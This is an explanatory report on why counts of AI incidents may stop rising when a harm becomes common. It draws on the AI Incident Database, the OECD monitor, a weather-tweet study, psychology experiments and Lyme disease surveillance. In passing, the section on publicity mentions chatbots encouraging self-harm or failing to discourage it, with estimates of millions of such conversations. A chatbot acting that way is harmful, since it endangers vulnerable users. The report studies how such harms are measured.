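# When common AI harms stop being reported

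## How a harm becomes a count, and what happens when fewer are reported

AI incident databases are public catalogues of cases where an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Both draw mainly on news stories, and neither can require a company or a victim to report anything. Researchers and officials count the entries to judge which AI harms are growing, because they have few other sources of data.

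It is hard to read a trend from those entries. *AI Incident Roundup*, the AIID's quarterly bulletin, logged 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 for the next three months (Atherton, 2026). The numbering of the entries implies 109 for February to April 2026. The count stayed nearly flat while use of AI grew substantially. ChatGPT alone went from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to roughly 850 million that December, according to figures collected in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

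The harm behind that line may have been stable, because each use of AI became safer about as fast as use grew. Or harm may have grown along with use, while people reported a shrinking share of it because it had stopped being unusual. The recorded count, meaning the number of occurrences on file for a period, would be the same in both cases. The second possibility is prevalence-driven under-reporting, in which an occurrence becomes less likely to be recorded because the harm has become common.

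The count climbed after April. Atherton (2026), in the August *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 148 new entries for May to July 2026, and by mid-November the numbering had reached 1828, another 210 in three and a half months. The rise partly reflects what an editor had time to research, and Atherton warns against reading it as a surge in harm, using Kosovo as the example. Reports of fake videos around the country's election prompted Atherton to look closely at local coverage and then search back through it for older cases. At least fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, compared with a total increase of 39 over the previous quarter. Other entries in the batch describe events from years earlier, including one from January 2020.

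### What goes into the two databases

The AIID depends on people noticing reports of incidents and submitting them. Anyone may submit a report, which is usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. They add that most contributors work passively, submitting an article about an incident after they happen to read it.

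Human editors then review the item. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for them to ask. Is there a specific event? Is there an identifiable AI system? Did that system help cause the harm? Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience? Is the evidence adequate? An item that fails may still enter the database as an "issue", the AIID's term for a hazard that has not yet produced a known harm, but it does not add to the incident count. Several articles about one event share a single entry.

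These are sensible questions for an archive of events, and they exclude some widespread harms by design. By default, Atherton and McGregor leave out aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events, and chatbot errors that never leave a private draft. They also leave out service outages, however many thousands of users complain, unless someone documents a serious consequence. They describe the result as a selective record, not a census. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) had already expected chatbots to cause trouble, because with millions of monthly users, even a small probability of an invented answer affects thousands of people in much the same way.

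The AIM uses software where the AIID uses volunteers and editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into clusters, each covering one event. From the clusters tagged as AI-related, a small language model removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common article label overrides the cluster's label. About 1,000 AI events enter this process each day, and the OECD reports the output as around ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of thirty in another.

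By mid-November 2026 the OECD's AIM had about 19,051 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AIID. Its software gathers articles for four days after an event, and an article that appears later will probably start a new entry, so the larger count does not mean that the AIM has found ten times as much harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend pieces, one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

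News-based collections also probably favour incidents that are novel, emotive or centred on one person's story, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out. A harm becomes less novel as it spreads, so these collections are probably less likely to include new cases of it.

### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues picture the route into a public database as a funnel. An event has to get through six filters, one after another:

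1. Detection: the harm happens, and in a form that someone could notice.
2. Attribution: someone recognises that an AI system failed.
3. Recording: someone writes it down or logs it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who is willing to report it.
5. Capture: the database finds that report.
6. Scope: the report meets the database's definition of an incident.

A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user, goes viral and draws a public statement from its maker will pass all six within days. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The harm is real but spread thinly across many people, none of whom can afford to bring a claim. No journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having named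 the pattern.

Disclosure may be the filter that keeps the most incidents from being counted. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a story for the news site Axios, that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. The AIID had gathered fewer than 2,000 entries of all kinds since its launch. The comparison is loose, since a security incident in a company's log may be much milder than anything an AIID editor would accept. Still, somebody has already detected and logged these incidents, and outsiders learn of them as one round number, the kind of aggregate that the AIID's rules exclude. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI both require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither requires anyone to publish those reports.

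The reporting probability is the chance that one occurrence gets through all six filters, so it is the product of their pass rates. If half the occurrences that reached each filter got through, one in 64 would be recorded.

### The counting identity

Put together, these pieces give a simple identity:

recorded count = exposure × harm per use × reporting probability

Exposure is the amount of use that gives the harm a chance to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Exposure multiplied by harm per use is the true number of harms, recorded or not. If people hold ten million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in 10,000 does some damage, and one in 100 of those reaches a database, there are 1,000 harms and ten entries. If use triples the next year and the reporting probability falls to a third of what it was, there are 3,000 harms but still ten entries.

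*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names the same three factors, as do Mengesha and colleagues, and both conclude that a raw count is not enough to separate them. The identity holds by definition, but it has three unknowns and the database supplies only one number. Other sources sometimes provide the exposure, but almost never the reporting probability, because calculating that requires knowing the true number of harms, which is what people wanted to find in the first place.

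### A simple model of falling reporting

How much growth could a falling reporting probability hide? A toy model gives some feel for the sizes involved. It is an illustration only, and its numbers are not estimates for any real harm. Let *N* be the true number of harms, and let the reporting probability *p* fall as a power of *N*:

*p* = *k* × *N*⁻ᵃ

Here *k* is a constant that sets the starting level. The recorded count *C* is the reporting probability times the true number, so

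*C* = *p* × *N* = *k* × *N*¹⁻ᵃ

The exponent *a* is the reporting elasticity. For small changes, it is the percentage by which the reporting probability falls when the true number of harms rises by one per cent. When *a* is zero, the reporting probability does not depend on how common the harm is.

Now start with 1,000 harms a year, of which one in ten gets reported, and let the harm grow a hundredfold, to 100,000.

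| Reporting elasticity (*a*) | Share reported afterwards | Entries afterwards (100 before) | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 3.2% | about 3,200 | about 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 1 | 0.1% | 100 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.04% | about 40 | falls to 0.4 times |

Any elasticity above zero hides some of the growth in harm, but the count falls only when the elasticity is above one. The rows between zero and one are easy to overlook because their counts still rise and so look normal. At 0.5, an analyst sees and reports a tenfold rise when the harm has grown a hundredfold.

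An elasticity of exactly one results when a database or newspaper has a fixed number of slots and fills all of them every year, so the same number of harms are recorded however many occur. The count falls only if something besides crowding happens, such as people losing interest or the slots going to other subjects.

Small changes in each filter may be enough, because the filters' probabilities multiply and their elasticities therefore add. Suppose each of the six filters became slightly tighter as the harm spread, with an elasticity of 0.2. That would not look alarming in any single filter, but the combined elasticity would be 1.2, as in the bottom row of the table.

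The weakest assumption in the model is that *a* stays constant. More plausibly, it is near zero while a harm is rare and newsworthy, and grows as the harm becomes familiar. The count would then climb, level off when the elasticity passes one, and decline, as it might if the problem were being brought under control, even though the true number of harms was rising the whole time.

Dividing by exposure, the usual remedy for a count that grows with use, does not fix this problem and can make it worse. If the hundredfold growth in the row for 0.5 came entirely from heavier use, harm per use would be unchanged. But the count would rise only tenfold while exposure rose a hundredfold, so entries per use would fall by 90 per cent. An analyst who trusted that rate would report a large gain in safety that had not occurred.

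### What it is easy to confuse this with

Under-reporting doesn't distort a trend if the share of harms reported stays constant. A database that catches one harm in a thousand both this year and next will count far too few harms but still show the correct growth rate. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they classify trends by comparing two periods, since a bias that is the same in both cancels out. They state that this requires the way of measuring to stay fixed. With prevalence-driven under-reporting, the bias no longer cancels out even when the database's own procedures never change, because people report a smaller share of harms as those harms become common.

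Genuine improvement is harder to rule out. Harm per use can fall, and for many AI systems it probably has. Abraham and colleagues, borrowing from infectious disease surveillance, sort AI harms into phases. In one phase, the harm is a routine feature of a system and occurs at a high, steady rate that safeguards have not reduced. In another, it still occurs, but less often per use and less severely, because safeguards are working. If people tire of reporting a harm in the first phase, counts alone could make it look like a harm in the second. Abraham and colleagues leave the final judgement to a panel of experts rather than a statistical model, which seems right, although experts who read the same news as everyone else may overlook the harms it leaves out.

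Publicity can also raise the reporting probability, because a famous case teaches people to recognise a harm and makes editors want more stories about it. This seems to have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Between 2024 and 2025, the matching entries in the AIM rose almost tenfold, and the distinct cases behind them went from one to three. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that, over the same two years, the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to about 4 million, a factor of 1.7. One and three are very small numbers, and a recorded case generally involves an injury or a death, whereas the estimate counts conversations. But entries clearly grew faster than the estimated harm, and the lawsuits and press coverage of those years are a likely reason. The reporting probability can still be very small, since fewer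 than one such conversation in a million led to a distinct case in the AIM.

Both effects could act on the same harm at different times, with publicity making reports more likely in the early years and familiarity making them less likely later. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention while making up a smaller share of all AI news. The smaller share does not show that familiarity is reducing reporting, because AI news has grown for many reasons, and that growth would lower the share even if journalists covered harms as readily as before.

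Reported counts can also change for reasons unrelated to how common a harm is. The OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its earlier entries to match. Reports also arrive late, sometimes by months, so the most recent part of any series tends to look low until they arrive. Attributing a fall in reports to a harm becoming common requires evidence that the probability of reporting each case fell as the harm spread, and preferably some idea of who stopped reporting and why.

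### Where reporting can give way

Reporting can fail in at least three places as a harm becomes common, and each leaves different traces.

Witnesses may stop reporting a harm once it becomes familiar. They can still report the hundredth scam call or invented citation, but it no longer seems worth the trouble. These witnesses include journalists and the AIID's contributors. Most contributors submit whatever they happen to come across, so a harm that newspapers stop covering also disappears from the submission queue. A contributor who has sent in thirty deepfake scams may not bother with the next. This kind of failure is the hardest to see from outside because it produces no backlog and no refusals. The purest example is that people talk less about unusual weather as it becomes normal.

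People may go on reporting harms after the recorder runs out of capacity to process the reports. Health departments face the same problem when they have more Lyme disease cases than their staff can investigate. When the AIID held little more than 300 incidents, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) warned in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that repetitive failures would quickly overwhelm human editors if each event needed manual work. They proposed a lighter form of record for near-copies of a known incident. Atherton and McGregor still list editor capacity among the things that determine what the database covers. A shortage of capacity usually shows up as a growing queue or a change of procedure.

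A rule may also exempt known problems. An authority that already understands a fault may see little point in collecting more reports of it, and may allow companies to summarise such reports or leave them out, as has happened with some medical devices. The reporting probability then drops suddenly on the day the rule takes effect, rather than gradually as in the model. The AIID's threshold of "ordinary inconvenience" could also come to exclude familiar harms without anyone rewriting it, because what an editor considers ordinary depends on how often the editor has seen it. A written exemption is easier to deal with because it has a date and a text, so an analyst can at least find out when the meaning of the count changed.

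## Unusual weather: people stop mentioning what still bothers them

Thermometers record temperatures whether or not anyone mentions them, so weather is a rare case in which researchers can measure both how often something unpleasant happened and how often people mentioned it.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) combined those two records in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They collected the tweets with a location in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, a total of 2.18 billion from 12.8 million users. They counted a tweet as being about weather if it contained a word from a fixed list, and checked this sorting by hand on 6,000 tweets. For each county and week, they then calculated the temperature anomaly, which is that week's temperature minus the county's average for the same week of the year in 1981–1990.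 If the last week of March was 3 °C colder than that average, the anomaly is −3 °C.

### How comment faded

The main regression relates the logarithm of the number of weather tweets in a county each week to the reference temperature and to more recent temperatures. It controls for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users. It also includes a constant for each county, because some places always talk more about the weather, and one for each year, because Twitter changed over the period. A third set of constants, one for each combination of state and calendar month, accounts for seasonal differences in what people talk about, for example between December and July in California.

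People commented more on a temperature that was unusual for their area and season than on the same temperature where it was normal. In mild weather, around 22 °C, they commented equally on unusual warmth and unusual cold. As temperatures became more extreme, they commented mostly on unusual cold in cold weather and unusual heat in hot weather. People in counties that had warmed over the previous five years also commented less on warm weather and more on cold.

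To find out how quickly this happened, Moore and colleagues used a 15-year history of temperature anomalies for each county and week to estimate how much each past year changed the response to the current anomaly. They analyzed the coldest quarter of the data and the humid weeks in the hottest quarter separately. In the cold sample, a week 3 °C below the reference temperature at first drew more tweets about the weather than a week at that temperature. After more than five consecutive years of such cold, the difference disappeared. The response to humid heat faded even faster, though those estimates are less precise.

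The years that dampened comment were those between two and eight years back, so Moore and colleagues took them as people's working idea of normal weather:

expected temperature = *w*₂*T*₂ + *w*₃*T*₃ + … + *w*₈*T*₈

Here *T*₂ is the temperature in the same place and week two years ago, and so on up to *T*₈ for eight years ago. The weights *w* add up to one and reflect how much each past year's temperature reduced comment, so they are largest for two to four years ago.

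A baseline this recent stays close to a slow trend. If temperatures rose by half a degree per decade and the baseline were centred four years back, the weather would seem only 0.2 °C warmer than usual, however long the warming had gone on. Moore and colleagues applied their formula to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. The United States becomes much hotter over the century relative to 1981–2010, but the average year is barely warmer than the moving baseline, and 26 per cent of years are cooler than it.

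That result depends on warming being slow compared with how long people remember past weather. A harm that triples every year would stay far above any baseline centred four years back, and people might go on finding it remarkable until its growth slowed. But a given week comes round only once a year, so five years of cold late Marches are only five repetitions. The weather data cannot show whether the number of repetitions matters more than the passing of time, but if it does, someone who meets a harm daily could get used to it within a week.

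### Habituation or adaptation?

A decline in tweets about unusual weather would be good news if people had adapted, for example by buying warmer coats or better heating, so that a cold week no longer did them much harm. But people might also tweet less because they had come to expect the cold, even though it hurt as much as before. Similarly, a fall in AI incident reports could mean that safeguards have improved or that witnesses have grown tired of reporting.

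Moore and colleagues therefore needed a measure of harm that did not depend on people mentioning the weather, so they used the mood of all tweets without weather words. Two standard word-scoring tools rated how positive or negative each tweet was. Earlier research had shown that people write more negatively when it is very hot or very cold. If weather tweets had been included, average mood would have improved simply because people had stopped complaining about the cold.

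Unusual cold, and unusual heat in humid weeks, still made tweets more negative after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on them. If people had adapted, this effect should have shrunk with repeated exposure, as the effect on comment did, but it didn't. People had changed their view of what was worth saying, so the drop in comment didn't show how much the weather still bothered them.

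This is the clearest evidence in the section for prevalence-driven under-reporting, but it has several weaknesses:

- Mood in tweets is a stand-in for harm. It does not measure illness, deaths or heating bills, and people may have adapted in ways that protected their health without improving their mood. Finding no sign of adaptation is also weaker than showing that there was none.
- People who tweet with their location switched on are not a random sample of Americans.
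- The tweets cover less than three years, while the exposure histories cover fifteen. The five-year fade comes mainly from comparing places and seasons with different recent weather. Nobody followed the same people as they lost interest.
- The heat results are shakier than the cold ones. When the researchers included dry heat as well, the initial effect shrank and the uncertainty grew a good deal.
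- News organisations may have led the change by covering familiar temperatures less. Media accounts made up less than 5 per cent of a sample of the tweets, so they cannot explain the result alone, but they could have influenced what everyone else talked about.

Moore and colleagues also limit their claim to ordinary temperatures. They think people may be slower to get used to storms, floods and wildfires, which do more damage and are harder to ignore. If the same is true of other harms, familiarity would mostly reduce reports of small ones. The test also requires people to feel the harm, so it would not work for harmful AI answers that users enjoy and rate highly.

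### When borderline cases stop counting

The people in the weather study presumably still knew it was cold. Familiarity might also change what people recognise as an instance of a problem, and then they would see nothing to report.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on this with Harvard students. In the simplest, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50 per cent. For the others, it fell in steps from 50 to 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The students whose mix stayed the same did not change their answers.

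The shift persisted even when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent. It also occurred in judgments that didn't involve colour. As threatening faces became rarer, 48 students shown 800 computer-generated faces started to see more of the neutral ones as threatening. Another 84 students acted as an ethics board for 240 research proposals, and they rejected more of the ambiguous ones when clearly unethical proposals became scarce.

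These findings concern problems that are becoming less common, whose decline an expanding concept would hide. One of the seven experiments tested whether concepts also shrink when examples become more common, as they would with a growing harm. Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 per cent, and the 22 students in the study became less likely to call the in-between shades blue. The team did not test faces or research proposals in that direction, so applying the result to judgements about harm is an extrapolation from coloured dots.

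Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes an explanation that makes the extrapolation plausible: people judge a case partly by where it ranks among others they have seen recently. A rude message looks bad in a week of polite ones and mild in a week of death threats. But Albrecht and Spektor question whether the effect is universal, because in experiments on body size it appeared when people judged women but not when they judged men. The evidence on women's bodies is also unsettled. In an experiment by Devine and colleagues (2022), young women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call in-between ones overweight. When Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, reran it in 2024 with 201 participants, the effect was not statistically significant. The replicators blame the original design, which they had kept,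 because it showed participants very few of the in-between bodies on which the effect should appear.

*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2017) provides more direct evidence on bad behaviour that becomes common. Its nine experiments varied how often participants encountered selfish and generous behaviour. Participants judged selfish acts to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common than when they were rare. Someone who thinks an act deserves less punishment probably has less reason to report it, although the experiments measured judgements and not reports.

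### Rare things are easier to miss

Research on visual search suggests the opposite effect, because people looking for a gun in luggage X-rays or a tumour in a scan miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Making targets rare can raise the share missed from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). By the same logic, witnesses should catch a larger share of a harm's occurrences as it spreads, and recorded counts would then exaggerate its growth.

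Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a task with rare targets (1 to 30 per cent of trials) and one with targets in about half the trials. People were about as good at telling targets from other things in both, but they wanted much more evidence before saying "yes" when targets were rare. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, though probably somewhat inflated, since smaller studies tended to report bigger effects. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people also respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of the resulting misses are easy to prevent.

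So rarity made the students in Levari and colleagues' study more willing to say "yes" and luggage screeners less willing. Feedback explains much of the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task online and analysed results from 51 people. Each person did the task twice, once with feedback on whether each answer was right and once without. In both versions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent. People called more of the in-between dots blue when they got no feedback, but fewer when they did, as in visual search. This is probably because feedback shows people how rare the targets have become. Without it, someone who keeps answering "no" may suspect that they have become too strict and start saying "yes" more readily.

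The visual-search result also seems the more robust of the two. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical experts to pick out abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rare, though the effect was smaller in experts. Without feedback, there was little or no shift in either direction. They also cite earlier studies in which people who already knew a target was rare could become more reluctant even without feedback.

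### What a witness would do

Suppose someone sees a fake video of a politician as such videos are becoming common. The visual-search research suggests that this person is more likely to spot the fake than before, especially if fact-checkers regularly confirm which videos are fake or the news has taught people to expect them. The dot experiments suggest that the person will still consider a blatant fake to be fake, but may no longer think a lightly altered clip counts as one. If the weather study is a guide, the person may recognise the fake and dislike it as much as ever, but not mention it to anyone.

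These effects would change a database in different ways. A shrinking concept should remove borderline cases first, so the remaining cases would look more severe on average even if the harm had not changed. Lost interest could reduce reports of clear cases too.

Better detection can offset a fall in reporting only up to a point, because nobody can spot more than 100 per cent of cases. If misses fall from 40 to 10 per cent, witnesses spot one and a half times as large a share as before. The gain can be bigger for things that are extremely rare at first. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players found 27 per cent of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time and 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, which is 3.4 times as large a share. But even with that gain,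 if the share of witnesses who report what they spot falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the probability that a witness both spots and reports a case drops by about two-thirds.

Those detection rates come from people who were asked to look. People who encounter a harm while doing something else may notice it much less often at first, so their detection could improve more and offset more of their loss of interest.

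## Lyme disease: health departments with too many cases to count

American laboratories have to report positive tests for Lyme disease to their state health department, so reports keep arriving no matter how common the disease becomes. But the departments had to investigate each report before counting it as a case, and several states could no longer keep up.

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that people catch from tick bites. It usually begins with fever, tiredness and a spreading red rash, and without treatment it can reach the heart, joints and nervous system. The United States began counting cases nationally in 1991. More than nine in ten reported cases come from high-incidence states in the Northeast, the mid-Atlantic region and the upper Midwest.

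### How a positive test became a case

Until 2022, health departments needed clinical details before they could include a positive test in the national count, as Kugeler, Earley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition*. Staff asked the patient's doctor about symptoms and classified the report as confirmed, probable, suspect or not a case. "Suspect" meant a positive test with no usable clinical details, because the doctor had not replied, the reply was too vague or nobody had asked. Only confirmed and probable cases went to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that compiles the national total.

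This took a lot of work per case counted. In 2010, Minnesota received 4,551 reports, all of which needed follow-up, and confirmed 28 per cent of them (Friedlander, Smith and Neitzel, 2013). As infections increased, the work became too much for several high-incidence states. They adopted their own shortcuts, and many of their cases never reached the CDC.

Kugeler, Cervantes and colleagues (2022) measured how many people with positive Lyme tests were left out of the national count in ten states in *Potential quantitative effect of a laboratory-based approach to Lyme disease surveillance*. On average, 55 per cent of the people who tested positive in 2012–2018 were counted. Investigators ruled out another 18 per cent, and 23 per cent were left out because nobody had obtained their clinical details. That last share ranged from 2 to 52 per cent, depending on the state and year.

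These figures show that many possible cases were missed, but they don't show that growing caseloads were the reason. The state with the most positive tests, about 13,700 a year, lacked clinical details for 18 per cent of them, compared with 31 per cent in the state with the fewest, about 1,400. This comparison is a weak test because larger states have more staff. The study also left out the states that had changed their methods most.

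Some details were missing because doctors did not supply them. In *Lyme Disease Surveillance in New York State* (2018), White, Noonan-Toly and colleagues examined three counties' reports from 2011. They obtained medical records for 118 people whose doctors had sent no clinical details despite at least three requests, and found that 50 of them had confirmed or probable Lyme disease. They also searched doctors' billing records for unreported patients. Together, the two searches raised the count by about 20 per cent.

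The billing search added 9 per cent to the count in Albany County, where Lyme disease was very common, and 15 and 20 per cent in two counties where it was still emerging. Differences in how many doctors took part could explain some of that gap, but there is no sign that doctors in the most affected county reported least. White and colleagues' results therefore offer little support for their suggestion that doctors may suffer from "reporting fatigue" in places where the disease has been common for over 30 years.

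### New York's one-in-five sample

New York found a more careful shortcut, which White, Lukacik and colleagues (2015) describe in *Lyme Disease Surveillance Using Sampling Estimation*. From 2007, a random number generator picked 20 per cent of the laboratory reports in participating counties, and local staff investigated only those. The state then calculated:

estimated cases = 5 × cases found in the sample + cases reported by doctors without a laboratory test

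Four counties with heavy workloads took part at first, and 19 did by 2013.

Suppose a county receives 1,000 positive tests. Staff investigate 200, find 100 cases and estimate a total of 500. Chance alone could put that estimate off by about 60 in either direction, which is accurate enough to follow a trend. With only 50 positive tests, staff would investigate ten and might estimate 25 cases, give or take 14, so the method suits places with many cases.

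Random selection gives each report a known 20 per cent chance of being investigated. If staff investigated only the reports they had time for, that chance would fall by an unknown amount as reports piled up. In three of nine comparisons, New York's estimate differed significantly from the count produced by a full investigation. That result is mixed, but it is a far smaller problem than losing an unknown share of cases.

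The method also needs a nearly complete set of reports to sample from. New York had one because 98 per cent of its laboratories reported electronically. AI incident databases are too incomplete, but a company's internal log of security incidents might be complete enough.

Sampling also makes clusters harder to detect. In 2021, a doctor alerted the authorities to two linked patients in hospital with Lyme carditis, a rare and occasionally fatal heart infection. New York was investigating only some of its cases, so officials could not immediately tell whether there was an unusual cluster. With a one-in-five sample, staff would have only a one-in-25 chance of investigating both patients. Beeson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Lyme Carditis Identified by a Novel Syndromic Surveillance Definition*, searched emergency-department records instead. They found 82 confirmed or probable cases from 2017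 to 2021, but the search missed the two patients who had prompted it.

New York's estimates also seem to be largely missing from the national total. The state counted 8,378 cases outside New York City in 2019, but the national figures include an average of only 4,345 a year for the whole state in 2017–2019. This is probably because the CDC collects records of individual cases, and four-fifths of the cases in a scaled-up estimate have no such record.

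### The rule change of 2022

From 1 January 2022, a new national case definition for Lyme disease allowed high-incidence states to report cases on laboratory evidence alone. Kugeler and colleagues compared 2022 with the average for 2017–2019, leaving out 2020 and 2021 because COVID-19 had disrupted reporting.

| Area | Reported cases per year, 2017–2019 | Reported cases, 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
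| United States | 37,118 | 62,551 | +69% |
| High-incidence states | 34,557 | 59,734 | +73% |
| Low-incidence states | 2,561 | 2,817 | +10% |
| New York | 4,345 | 16,798 | +287% |
| Massachusetts | 144 | 5,052 | +3,408% |
| Pennsylvania | 10,369 | 8,413 | −19% |
| New Hampshire | 1,506 | 1,085 | −28% |

Massachusetts has about seven million people and many ticks, but it contributed only 144 cases a year to the national figures. The state had changed what it sent to the CDC between 2015 and 2016 (Kontowicz, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Inclusion of environmentally themed search terms improves Elastic net regression nowcasts*). Anyone relying on the national figures would have thought Lyme disease had almost disappeared from the state.

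New York and Massachusetts together account for about two-thirds of the national increase. In the other high-incidence states combined, reported cases rose by 26 per cent, close to the average rise of 20 per cent that Kugeler and colleagues had predicted from the ten-state data. New York's increase is also smaller than it looks. Its reported cases at most doubled from the state's 2019 count, and some of that difference comes from including New York City.

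Kugeler and colleagues attribute the national jump mainly to the new method rather than to more disease. The small rise in low-incidence states fits that explanation, because a year with more ticks might have raised the numbers there too. But those states still had to collect clinical details, and the new definition was stricter about which probable cases they could report, which could have hidden a real increase.

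### Old infections, new tests and missing rashes

The old system would have been right to exclude some of the additional cases counted in 2022. The blood tests look for antibodies, which can persist for months or years after treatment, so a positive result may reflect an old infection. The new count also includes people whom an investigator would previously have ruled out. In the ten-state study, they made up 18 per cent of those with positive tests.

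The ages of the new cases suggest that this matters. The reported rate rose by 12 per cent among children aged five to nine but more than doubled among people aged 75 to 79. Older people may be tested more and have had more years to catch the disease. They may also be more likely to have later-stage Lyme disease, which the tests detect better, so some of the extra cases among them are probably genuine.

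The tests were changing too. In 2019 regulators cleared a version that was better at detecting early infections, which would raise the count. But the laboratories' computer systems had no specific code for it, so some health departments had trouble receiving or recognising its results and would count fewer cases.

The new rule also removed some cases, which may explain why Pennsylvania and New Hampshire reported fewer. High-incidence states could no longer count a rash that a doctor had diagnosed without a laboratory test. In five of the states that Kugeler and colleagues studied before the change, these diagnoses made up an average of 18 per cent of confirmed cases. The rule also excluded people whose only evidence was one particular antibody test, without the usual first-stage test. In the seven states with data on test types, these people made up 38 per cent of everyone with a positive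 result. Kugeler and colleagues had warned that counts could fall in states where such results were common, but did not name them.

The national count rose again in 2023, to about 90,000, according to *Lyme Disease*, a guide for doctors from the testing company Quest Diagnostics. That is over 40 per cent more than in the first year of the new rule, so something else must have changed. Laboratories received specific codes for the newer tests in early 2023, which may have helped more results get reported, but infections could also have risen. If the count can grow that much in a year without a new definition, the 2022 jump does not precisely measure how many cases the old system missed.

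Even the higher figure is far below the estimated 476,000 Americans whom doctors diagnose with Lyme disease each year, an estimate based on insurance claims. Reported cases equalled about 8 per cent of that estimate before the change and 13 per cent in 2022. These percentages probably understate the share of true cases that gets reported, because some of the diagnosed patients presumably did not have the disease. They also don't show whether that share had been falling, because both use the same estimate.

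### Nova Scotia counted the same years twice

Nova Scotia, a Canadian province where the reported rate of Lyme disease is almost five times the national rate, made a similar change in January 2023. Officials could apply the new rule to earlier laboratory results, which gave them two counts for 2018–2022. In *Changing case definition*, Nsitem, Cram and colleagues (2026) report 1,745 confirmed cases under the old rule and 4,238 under the new one. The old count varied with no clear trend, while the new one clearly rose.

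Nsitem and colleagues found that the two counts differed by 33 per cent in 2018, 18 per cent in 2019, 62 per cent in 2020 and 129 per cent in 2022. If these are percentages of the average of the two counts, as the five-year totals suggest, the old count was about 72 per cent of the new one in 2018, 83 per cent in 2019, 53 per cent in 2020 and 22 per cent in 2022.

The disease was spreading while the old count stayed flat, so the reporting elasticity was about one. But the reported share did not start to fall until 2020, when COVID-19 took staff away from following up Lyme tests. Follow-up never fully returned to its earlier level. The health service lost capacity as cases rose, and the provincial totals are not enough to separate the two causes.

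The geographic pattern is better evidence that caseload mattered. Nova Scotia's Western Zone has the province's highest rate of Lyme disease. Under the new rule, it had most of the province's cases in every year with location data. Under the old rule, it had most of them from 2018 to 2020 but 15 per cent or less in 2021 and 2022. COVID-19 affected the whole province, yet the Western Zone lost most of its share of the old count. A single local decision to stop following up tests could have produced this pattern, but that decision seems most likely where the most reports are waiting.

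The new count may exaggerate how fast the disease spread. A test about 25 per cent better at finding early infections came into use in April 2021, although the upward trend remained when Nsitem and colleagues adjusted for it. Doctors also ordered more tests over the period, and the number of tests followed a similar trend to the new count. More infections would lead to more tests, but so would greater awareness, and doctors would then find cases they had previously missed.

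### Influenza in 2009: ending the count on purpose

One by one, American states changed how they counted Lyme disease cases. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised countries to stop trying to count every case, and explained why.

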